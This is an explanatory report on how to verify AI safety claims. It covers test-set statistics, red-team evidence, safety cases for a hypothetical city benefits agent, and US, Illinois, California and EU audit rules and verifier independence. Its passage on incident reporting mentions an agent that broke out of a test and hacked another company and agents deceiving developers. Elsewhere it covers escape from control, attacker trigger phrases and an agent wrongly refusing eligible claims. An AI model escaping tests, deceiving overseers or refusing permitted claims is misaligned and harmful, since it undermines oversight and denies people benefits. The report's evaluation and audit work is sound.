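Public test sets are large enough to measure common failures but far too small for rare ones. Kaur calculates that AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can at best support an upper bound of 1 in 174 on the failure rate. The largest of the eight test sets in the same review has 2,100 items and can support a bound of 1 in 701. Developers often don't publish enough data for anyone to calculate these bounds. In nine safety documents, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

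The bound also applies to each set of conditions separately. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on networks, plans on a few hundred runs per condition to support a claim of "below 1%". If the city wants that assurance for every combination of four languages and three types of claim, it needs 3,600 runs, or 300 for each of the 12 combinations.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the verifier makes 300 test claims by writing thirty and producing ten versions of each. An agent that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each family of versions and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs count as about 158 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. Kaur warns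 that this is only a rough adjustment.

What counts as a run also matters. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a harmful response from its Claude 2 model, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Nobody outside Anthropic can work out the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

### Where the arithmetic breaks

All of this assumes that the test cases resemble the ones the agent will meet. Suppose the 300 test claims are all in English, a third of the city's claimants write in other languages, and the agent wrongly refuses all of their claims. The test would find no failures and the calculated upper bound would be 1%, but the real failure rate would be 33%. Testing more English claims would not reveal the problem. Without some reason to think that the test cases represent real ones, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in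 use.

Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. The test prompts were roughly three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Some of this gap is to be expected, because the tests imitate attackers and the questions came from ordinary use. The city can easily make its test resemble real use by drawing closed claims at random from last year's files, in whatever languages they come.

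A clean result may also mean that nobody looked hard enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse events whenever a study reports none. If the verifier's scoring misses half of the agent's failures, 300 clean runs support only the claim that the failure rate is below 2%.

The calculation is even less reliable when someone is trying to cause a failure. The 3/*n* rule assumes that failures happen by chance, but a fraudster chooses which claims to submit. If an odd phrase makes the agent approve any claim, it may appear in only one in a million honest claims, but a fraudster can include it every time. Even an unskilled attacker can keep trying until a rare failure occurs.

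Persistence helps attackers even more if they keep the progress made in failed attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start an AI agent ten times at each step, and it fails all forty times. They want to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the forty failures support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, they support the claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume the agent is no better at any step in real use than in the test, and the test cannot establish that. The city's verifier should therefore ask whether a fraudster can save a half-finished application and come back to it.

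Verifiers can hire their own attackers, but they have to count the trials properly. If an expert makes a hundred attempts, each based on the response to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial means starting afresh, for instance with a different expert. A single trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of acceptable ones. If unsafe systems fail on 1 prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones half as often, the team's failure to break a system is as informative as running about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list without a failure. But if the team also breaks 85% of acceptable systems, its failure is only weak evidence that the system is acceptable. Hardly any developers publish how often their testers succeed against a system known to be unsafe.

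### A small safety case

The city now has to combine several claims and kinds of evidence. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say safety cases were formally introduced in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case has claims, evidence, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claims. People tend to leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example that uses evidence to directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough.

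For the benefits agent, the top safety claim might be that fewer than 1 in 100 eligible benefit claims will end in a wrongful refusal between January and June. The results in this table are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recommends refusing fewer than 1 in 100 eligible claims | 300 eligible claims drawn at random from last year's files, with no wrongful recommendations | The eligibility rules change in April |
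| No refusal goes out without an officer's approval | Settings of the letter-sending system; 50 failed attempts to get round them | An administrator changes the settings |
| Officers catch most of the agent's mistakes | Officers caught 31 of 40 wrong refusals planted in their queues | Officers grow tired or come to trust the agent |
| The agent in use is the agent tested | The vendor's written promise; version numbers in the daily log | **Weakest link:** the developer can alter the model without changing the agent's version number |

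The argument is that if the first and last claims hold, and this year's applicants resemble last year's, the top claim follows even if officers approve everything they are shown. The officers provide a margin of safety. The claim about approval needs hardly any statistics, because ordinary software enforces it and a verifier can read the settings. Where the city has the choice, it is better off removing a power from the agent than measuring how rarely the agent misuses it.

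The weakest part of the claim is that the agent in use is the one that was tested, because the test results depend on this and the city can't confirm it alone. If the developer updates the model, the 300 clean runs will be from a different system, and the vendor may not know. The city could insist on a contract that fixes the model for six months, or rerun the test after every change. Otherwise it is relying on officers who missed nine out of forty mistakes.

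Lee and colleagues built a safety case for a real government pilot in which AI replaced one of the two people who score each tender. Tenders have no correct scores, so they argued that a person and an AI together were at least as consistent as two people. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it, against a limit of 5%. The reasoning is sensible, but the evidence is thin. The difference of 0.2 percentage points amounts to less than one tender in 200. Lee and colleagues report 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, but if each tender counts once, six inconsistent results in 200 give an upper bound of nearly 6%. Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. The city has an easier task, because most benefit claims have a right answer.

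A tidy table can also create false confidence. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which people use a safety case merely to approve a decision already made. They object that developers mostly use AI safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. This criticism of developers is fair, but the city did not design its agent, so it has to ask the vendor for the part of the case that covers design.

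### Who decides what is safe enough

The city could not have derived its threshold of 1 in 100 from testing. One reasonable basis for a threshold is the performance of the people the agent replaces, as in the tender pilot. But many offices have never measured their own mistakes, and if their staff performed poorly, the threshold will be lenient.

Some risk remains below any limit, and somebody has to accept it. In safety engineering this person is called the "risk owner". British regulators commonly expect the owner to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking further precautions until their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. In the city's case the risk owner would be a senior official, but the people who could lose their homes are tenants, which is a good reason to consult them before setting the limit.

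Carmakers can work to an international standard that sets safety levels for particular hazards. Frontier AI has no equivalent, and developers largely choose their own thresholds. Kaur shows how a regulator could derive a threshold from a stated judgement about how much worse one mistake is than another. Suppose the regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It would then need 915 test runs without harm to distinguish a model with a 1% harm rate from one with half that rate. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, it would need more than 92,000. The factor of a hundred is a value judgement, but people can see it and dispute it.

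### The FRONTIER Act's balance of benefits and risks

A bill in Congress sets a much vaguer threshold. The FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in committee, would have IVOs assess whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), mitigation is acceptable if it is enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls this the benchmark for IVO assessments. A catastrophe is, roughly, a single incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by assisting with weapons, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without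 meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

There is a case for weighing benefits against risks. Regulators judge medicines in much the same way, and a rule that tolerated no risk would ban every model. Feakins and colleagues note that if the possible harm is human extinction, its severity looks infinite, so even a negligible probability seems too high.

The definition is hard to apply. Suppose a verifier puts a model's benefits at $10 billion a year and the cost of the catastrophe at $1 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1%. No test can measure that chance directly, because testers can't run a year of worldwide use 300 times. If one expert estimates 0.1% and another 5%, the model passes only on the first estimate. The benefits are just as hard to estimate. The definition does not specify whose expectations count, how to weigh a cured disease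 against a death, or whether to include benefits that people could get from a rival's model anyway. The developer will have the most detailed forecasts, but also a strong incentive to be optimistic.

Taken literally, the definition also has some odd results. A model with $10 billion in benefits would pass even if it were certain to cause an incident with $2 billion in damage. A very useful model could pass with weaker safeguards than a mediocre one. And once the benefits exceed the risk, the definition requires no further precautions, however cheap. If a model's expected harm is $5 billion and a $1 million repair would halve it, the model passes without the repair, which the British test would require.

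Regulations could fill some of these gaps. The U.S. House bill would have each would-be IVO propose its own metrics and methods, and the Commerce Department would decide whether they were adequate. If officials don't also settle how to value benefits and harms, two IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and the developer would choose which to hire.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill lets companies decide whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweigh the costs, even though they have a strong incentive to release it. He is right about the initial decision, but an IVO would review the largest developers' safeguards and, as Carson acknowledges, the government could halt a release.

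A verifier could apply the definition in extreme cases, such as a model of little use whose safeguards plainly fail. In most other cases, the verifier would be making a political judgement and presenting it as a technical one. A more modest approach would be to test whether the safeguards work as described, then redo the developer's weighing of benefits against risks with half the benefits and ten times the risk. If the model no longer passes, the verifier should report that the verdict depends on the developer's estimates.

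## What current laws and commitments require

As of early December 2026, no American law in force requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. In Europe, officials can already demand access to the most powerful models to examine them, but the makers of most high-risk AI products are allowed to check their own products.

The benefits office therefore can't expect much help from the law. It should still find out who is legally required to produce what, because any report a developer has to publish is free evidence, and because a vendor may describe a voluntary promise as a legal duty.

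### Illinois

Levi and colleagues say the governor signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 7. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the section of the act that requires it to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models as it releases them, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other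 things, how the company sets its danger thresholds and manages the risks of using its own models internally.

The company chooses its own thresholds. An auditor who thought them reckless would have no duty to say so if the company had described and followed them. The auditor comes closest to judging adequacy in a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, which includes whether the senior people in charge have real authority.

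The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the act. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The act does not mention interviewing staff or running tests on the model. An auditor could argue that the act implies a right to do both, but would be wise to get that right written into the contract.

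Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask for access to the report, that version is redacted too, so the people who enforce the act see roughly what the public sees. But the drafters exempted unredacted reports that officials hold from public-records requests, so they evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit.

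MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay until 2028 gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary auditing expertise. The first public report might not appear until 2029, because the duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, and the act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit.

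Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under half an hour. A company can be fined for skipping the audit or for breaking its own framework, so an auditor's finding could lead to a penalty, but there is no fine for choosing lenient thresholds.

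The ban on misleading statements may matter as much as the audit. It appears to apply from January 2027, and it isn't limited to formal documents, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. A developer that falsely claims in public to monitor its models for catastrophic risk could be fined, even though no law required it to make the claim. The ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. It concerns catastrophic risk and large developers, so it would not help the city against a false claim about wrongful refusals.

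Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. An agent that broke out of a test and hacked another company, as OpenAI's did in July, would not count on that ground if nobody was hurt. It might still count if the agent deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An auditor who reads only the reported incidents could therefore miss the most informative ones.

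The act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so an Illinois city could not pass its own ordinance requiring audits. The city could presumably still require an audit as a condition of buying a product, because setting terms as a customer is not regulation.

### California

California's law on IVOs, SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, explicitly states that nobody has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system. An IVO doesn't have to audit compliance with state law to register. CBS News was wrong about SB 813 when it headlined its September report on California's two new laws with the words "requiring independent audits, assessments".

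By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency, a state body, must decide how auditors can apply for IVO status, what qualifies them and when they should lose it. It must consider their technical staff, methods and independence from the companies they assess. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companion law, AB 1405, creates the registry of AI auditors.

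Under SB 813, an independent verification organization (IVO) will report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting at least 12 months after its designation, on its methods and any changes in its funding or governance. The bill does not require anyone to publish assessment results, so a buyer who wants to know what an IVO found will have to ask the company that paid for the assessment.

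SB 813's definition of AI covers far more than frontier models, which gives it one advantage over the Illinois act for the benefits office. Once the scheme is running, a California city could look for a designated IVO to assess its benefits agent. Until then, the city can hire any auditor, but it has no official list of IVOs to choose from.

Earlier versions of SB 813 were much stronger. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and to withdraw certificates from those that fell short. If a certified product then injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

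Legislators later replaced the certifying bodies with IVOs under a new state commission and dropped the legal protection. A further draft set standards for all AI auditors and additional criteria for those that wanted to be IVOs. The final law omits both the commission and the state-written standards for all AI auditors. On September 15, the bill tracker GovBuddy still described the commission as part of the law, so summaries are worth checking against the text.

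Dropping the legal protection removed the best commercial reason for a developer to volunteer for an audit. It was probably still the right decision, because a tenant wrongly refused a home should not have to overcome a presumption created by an auditor whom the vendor chose and paid. Under the final law, a court can treat the fact that an audit took place as relevant but not conclusive, which leaves a careful vendor some reason to commission one.

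### The European Union

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for products built for particular uses. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to another already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but it also gives developers a reason not to search hard.

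Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Under Article 92 of the act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can draw those experts from a scientific panel of 60 members, who can also alert it to a model they consider dangerous. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

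These powers are stronger than any that American officials have under the state laws, but the Commission does not have to examine every model, and a developer could go years without an examination.

The EU AI Act classes AI systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for benefits as high-risk, so the vendor of an agent like the city's would have to manage its risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. Under Article 43, however, the vendor assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, and products like medical devices that already need outside approval.

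These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as benefits. A buyer should check which date applies before relying on them. It should also treat the vendor's declaration as the vendor's own safety claim.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed American proposal. Its two kinds of outside check apply to two groups of developers, large and very large, that have trained a model above the same 10²⁶ threshold. A large developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. A very large one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

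The federal bill counts spending, so it covers some companies that the Illinois act misses. A start-up that has spent $3 billion and earned $100 million would need an audit under the federal bill but not under the Illinois act. Neither would cover a start-up with no revenue, whatever it had built. The federal bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, which seems a mistake because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing power. A model below the computing threshold in 2029 may be more dangerous than one above it today.

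A U.S. House of Representatives bill would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit. The audit section repeats much of the Illinois text almost word for word, but it gives the auditor access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials. The auditor would check only whether the developer followed its own framework, while the Illinois auditor also checks the developer's other duties. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write minimum requirements for those frameworks, which might stop developers from promising too little.

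Very large developers would also need an IVO to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The IVO would report at least every six months, and each report would set off a fixed sequence:

1. The IVO sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold it back.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
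3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the government its response with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The IVO must also report within seven days if new evidence overturns an earlier favourable finding. It must alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then suspend the model, at first for up to about 45 days. Breaking such an order could cost a company $10 million a day and send an individual to prison for up to ten years.

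The bill is weakest when an IVO finds the safeguards inadequate but the danger isn't imminent. A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but ignoring the IVO's advice is not on the bill's list of finable violations. A company could reply on time that it planned to do very little. How much force the advice has would depend largely on the rules the under secretary is supposed to write on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

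The IVO has more to lose from a bad result. The under secretary must revoke its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to carry out. This exception is sensible because it protects a verifier that reports problems honestly, but it may also encourage IVOs to list every weakness they can think of in case one later matters. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so losing its licence would be the main penalty for careless work.

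None of this would happen soon. If Congress passed the bill on July 1, 2027, officials would have until the end of December to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO got its licence in April 2028, very large developers would have until April 2029 to hire one, and the first report might arrive that October.

The bill's prospects are also uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Democrats have since won both chambers. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3, it lapses and a member would have to reintroduce it.

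Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), it would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. That would fix the weakness in the July bill. Trahan published an outline on November 19 but had not released the full text by the end of the month.

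Other bills differ mainly in how much they would require. The VET AI Act would leave outside evaluation voluntary. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review models before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model without anyone's approval. Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, wants AI companies to hold federal charters that they renew every ten years, and wants the government to test high-risk systems before release.

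### Promises to the White House

The administration has so far preferred agreements. The executive order on AI security that President Trump signed on June 2 relies on developers' cooperation, as does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29. Shortly after the order was signed, Obernolte and Trahan released the first draft of their federal framework, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws.

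The accord was given deadlines in December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Auditors could use January to learn how each company works, but a favourable audit issued that month would mean little without agreed standards to measure the company against.

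The accord carries no penalties, so a company that misses these dates would face little more than embarrassment. From January, however, Illinois could fine a company for making a false public statement about how it handles catastrophic risk. The accord could still lead to the first outside audits of American frontier developers on a common government timetable, a year before the Illinois duty begins. If the companies publish the results, the public will learn more from this voluntary accord than it has so far from any statute.

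### The requirements compared

| Measure and status | Who is covered | Who checks | Access | Publication | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois act:** enacted; audits from January 2028 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million a year | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
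| **California SB 813:** enacted; designation rules due by January 2028 | Auditors that want IVO status | A state agency checks the auditors | The auditor's application and supporting documents | Criteria go online; IVOs report yearly to the agency and legislature | The auditor can lose its IVO status |
| **EU rules for models with systemic risk:** in force | Developers of general-purpose models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The developer; outside evaluators under the voluntary code; the Commission if it chooses | The Commission can demand documents, the model and source code | Under the code, summaries where they help to reduce risk | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
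| **EU rules for high-risk systems:** enacted; check the start date | Makers of systems for listed uses, including public benefits | Usually the maker itself | The maker's own records, which regulators can request | Declaration of compliance and an entry in an EU database | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| **FRONTIER Act, compliance audit:** proposed | Large developers | A competent third party | Materials, records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Fine of up to $1 million a day |
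| **FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment:** proposed | Very large developers | A federally licensed IVO | The same, unredacted and on request | The same; the government gets the full report | Daily fines for obstruction; suspension if catastrophe is imminent |
| **White House Accord:** voluntary | Six companies | Outside auditors the companies hire | Whatever the company agrees to | Whatever the company agrees to | No penalty |

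The benefits agent appears in only one row of the table, and the vendor usually does that check itself. None of these measures requires a check of the agent if the city using it is outside Europe. From 2028, such a city may be able to read an Illinois audit of the developer whose model its vendor uses, and learn whether that developer keeps its promises about catastrophic risks.

### Whether federal law should override the states

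Congress can replace state laws with a national one (preemption). Disagreement over whether it should do so for AI is the main obstacle to a federal audit law, and the debate is confusing because people are referring to different clauses.

The FRONTIER Act came from the June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. That draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), had a broad override of state laws that would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The override would have covered state rules on how companies build AI models, including, by Saxena's account, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower but, as introduced, has no expiry date. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency,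 outside audits and incident reporting.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, criticised the three-year clause at a conference on December 1. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He attributed the clause to the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't contain it. His objection is stronger against the bill as written, because an override without an end date lasts until Congress changes it.

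It is also unclear which state laws the bill would displace. Illinois could keep its audits if "new" obligations are those created after the federal act, but not if they are any that go beyond what federal law requires. Trahan's office expected federal laws to displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 813 would probably survive on either reading because it places no obligation on developers. States could also keep rules for state purchasing and for organisations that use AI, which matters more to the benefits office than the rest of the dispute.

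DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the sponsors justify overriding state AI laws by the need for uniform rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, worries that states will define AI products differently and that the costs will fall hardest on small businesses. His association estimates that an override would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the whole estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

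That estimate has very little bearing on audits. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone, on many subjects, and only three states have frontier safety laws of this kind. The Illinois audit wouldn't affect small businesses either, because it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Security is the better argument for uniformity. If ten states each required their own audit, ten teams of outsiders might need to see a developer's most sensitive material, and its safety staff would spend much of the year answering nearly the same questions.

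Fiefia argues for the states as "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can copy. The FRONTIER Act is good evidence for this, because much of its audit clause comes from Illinois. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has made a similar point, using the term "reverse federalism" for matching state laws that set a national standard before Congress acts. OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in negotiating the Illinois law, so it is hard to describe it as imposed without the industry's involvement.

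The quality of the federal rules matters as much as their reach. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft the best federal proposal on frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law. The narrower FRONTIER Act partly addresses that criticism. Still, a state that found a serious gap in the federal audits would have to persuade Congress to fill it, and Congress has been slow to legislate on the subject.

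The administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission can erase a state law this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

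Butler is right that an executive order can't repeal a statute, and the Illinois act stands. But pressure may weaken a state law without a court ruling. Colorado faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI over its AI law, and in May it replaced the law with a weaker one before any judge had decided the cases.

Trahan's November outline offers a compromise in which federal law sets a minimum and states may keep laws that protect people more. This is close to Butler's request that Congress build on the strongest state laws. But it can be hard to decide which of two laws protects people more. A state might require one audit a year that judges whether safeguards are adequate, while federal law requires two a year that check only compliance. Neither law is clearly stricter, so a developer subject to both would have good reason to go to court.

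The Illinois act lets state officials designate a federal law whose audits and incident reports are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Developers may then comply with the state act by following the federal law. A developer that breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois act, and the state can fine it. A federal audit requirement could therefore replace the Illinois one without overriding state law, but only if it met the equivalence standard.

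## Choosing a verifier who is independent and able

No American law assigns the benefits office a verifier, so the city in this invented example advertises for one and receives three bids. A large consulting firm has audited banks for decades, but it earns commission when other cities buy the vendor's agent. A small nonprofit has excellent testers, but its lead tester worked for the vendor until March. A university group knows housing benefit thoroughly, but it keeps its files on a shared drive that half the department can open. The city has to work out which of these problems a contract can fix.

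### Questions for the bidders

The simplest question about independence is whether auditors own shares in the company they audit. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold none and everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. This is hard because former employees of a private AI company often can't sell their shares at short notice, and anyone with an index fund may own a small stake in several developers.

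Fees need closer investigation. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once the client pays 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI auditors could stay below those thresholds, because there are so few developers. An auditor with six equal clients gets about 17% of its fees from each. The city should count everything a bidder earns from the vendor, including consulting fees and commission.

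A fee that doesn't depend on the findings is necessary, but a verifier may still be lenient with a company in the hope of winning next year's contract. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls for assessors to rotate after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in Britain must. The drawback is that each new verifier has to learn the system from scratch.

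People who move between verifiers and developers are the hardest problem, because the best testers often learned their trade at the companies they now test. The nonprofit's lead tester probably knows where the agent is weak, but may also have friends at the vendor or resent it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving such people a narrow technical job and having someone else lead. The contract can also bar the lead from joining the vendor for a year afterwards. METR's conflict-of-interest policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), has a good test for doubtful cases. Staff write down the whole conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less.

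The city should also ask what the verifier may publish. METR did early trial work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under nondisclosure agreements that didn't allow it to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. For that reason, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the work shouldn't be considered an audit of those models. A bidder who has signed a similar agreement with the vendor can advise the city but can't warn anyone else.

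It is easier to judge a bidder's skill with a test than from a CV. The city could have its own staff plant five faults in a copy of the agent, give that copy to each bidder, and count how many faults each one finds in a week. A bidder who doesn't know the benefit rules may miss a wrongful refusal that a caseworker would spot at once.

Finally, the verifier will hold claimants' income records and perhaps the vendor's secrets. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to material that only a few of its staff may see (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). The university group has no such system, but the city can run the tests on its own computers.

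A contract can deal with the shared drive and the recent employee, but it can't do much about a consulting firm that profits whenever the agent sells, so the city should turn that firm down. The other two could bid together, as long as one named person signs the report and answers for all of it. The city would also be wise to let its internal auditor make the choice, rather than the officials who bought the agent.

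### Who picks and who pays

The city is paying for its own check, so the vendor doesn't fund it. A frontier developer, however, has millions of customers, and none of them will pay for an audit that benefits all the others. Philanthropists and the developers themselves now provide most of the money.

Letting the developer choose and pay the verifier has advantages. It needs no new law or institution, and the developer knows which expertise it lacks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and to add expertise and independent methods. The arrangement works well for a developer that wants to know the truth, but it also lets a developer look for a verifier who will write a flattering report.

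A verifier that refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer in other ways. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses free computing credits from them and needs them to give it access. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says of these companies that evaluators "have to stay on their good side", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

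A pooled fund would let developers pay for assessments without choosing the assessors. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, and an independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors. Six developers would raise between $60 million and $300 million. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's budget at £66 million a year. The plan's weakness is that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would bring the fund's founders together and provide the initial money. The fund could still be independent, but that would depend heavily on who appoints its board.

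The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them from an industry fee and assign them to audits. It wants private auditors to do the testing because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. The proposal's main strength is that a developer could no longer drop an auditor it found too harsh. Its main flaw is that the fee is opt-in, so a developer expecting a bad report could stay out. The clearinghouse would also face the same political pressure that led the federation to prefer private auditors. But outsiders can check whether officials followed a public, random assignment list much more easily than whether they softened a test report.

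The state could instead pay private verifiers from taxes. METR already receives some public money from the UK institute and from a contract with the European AI Office. Verifiers would then not depend on developers for money, but taxpayers would pay to check some of the richest companies in the world, and the next government may cut the budget.

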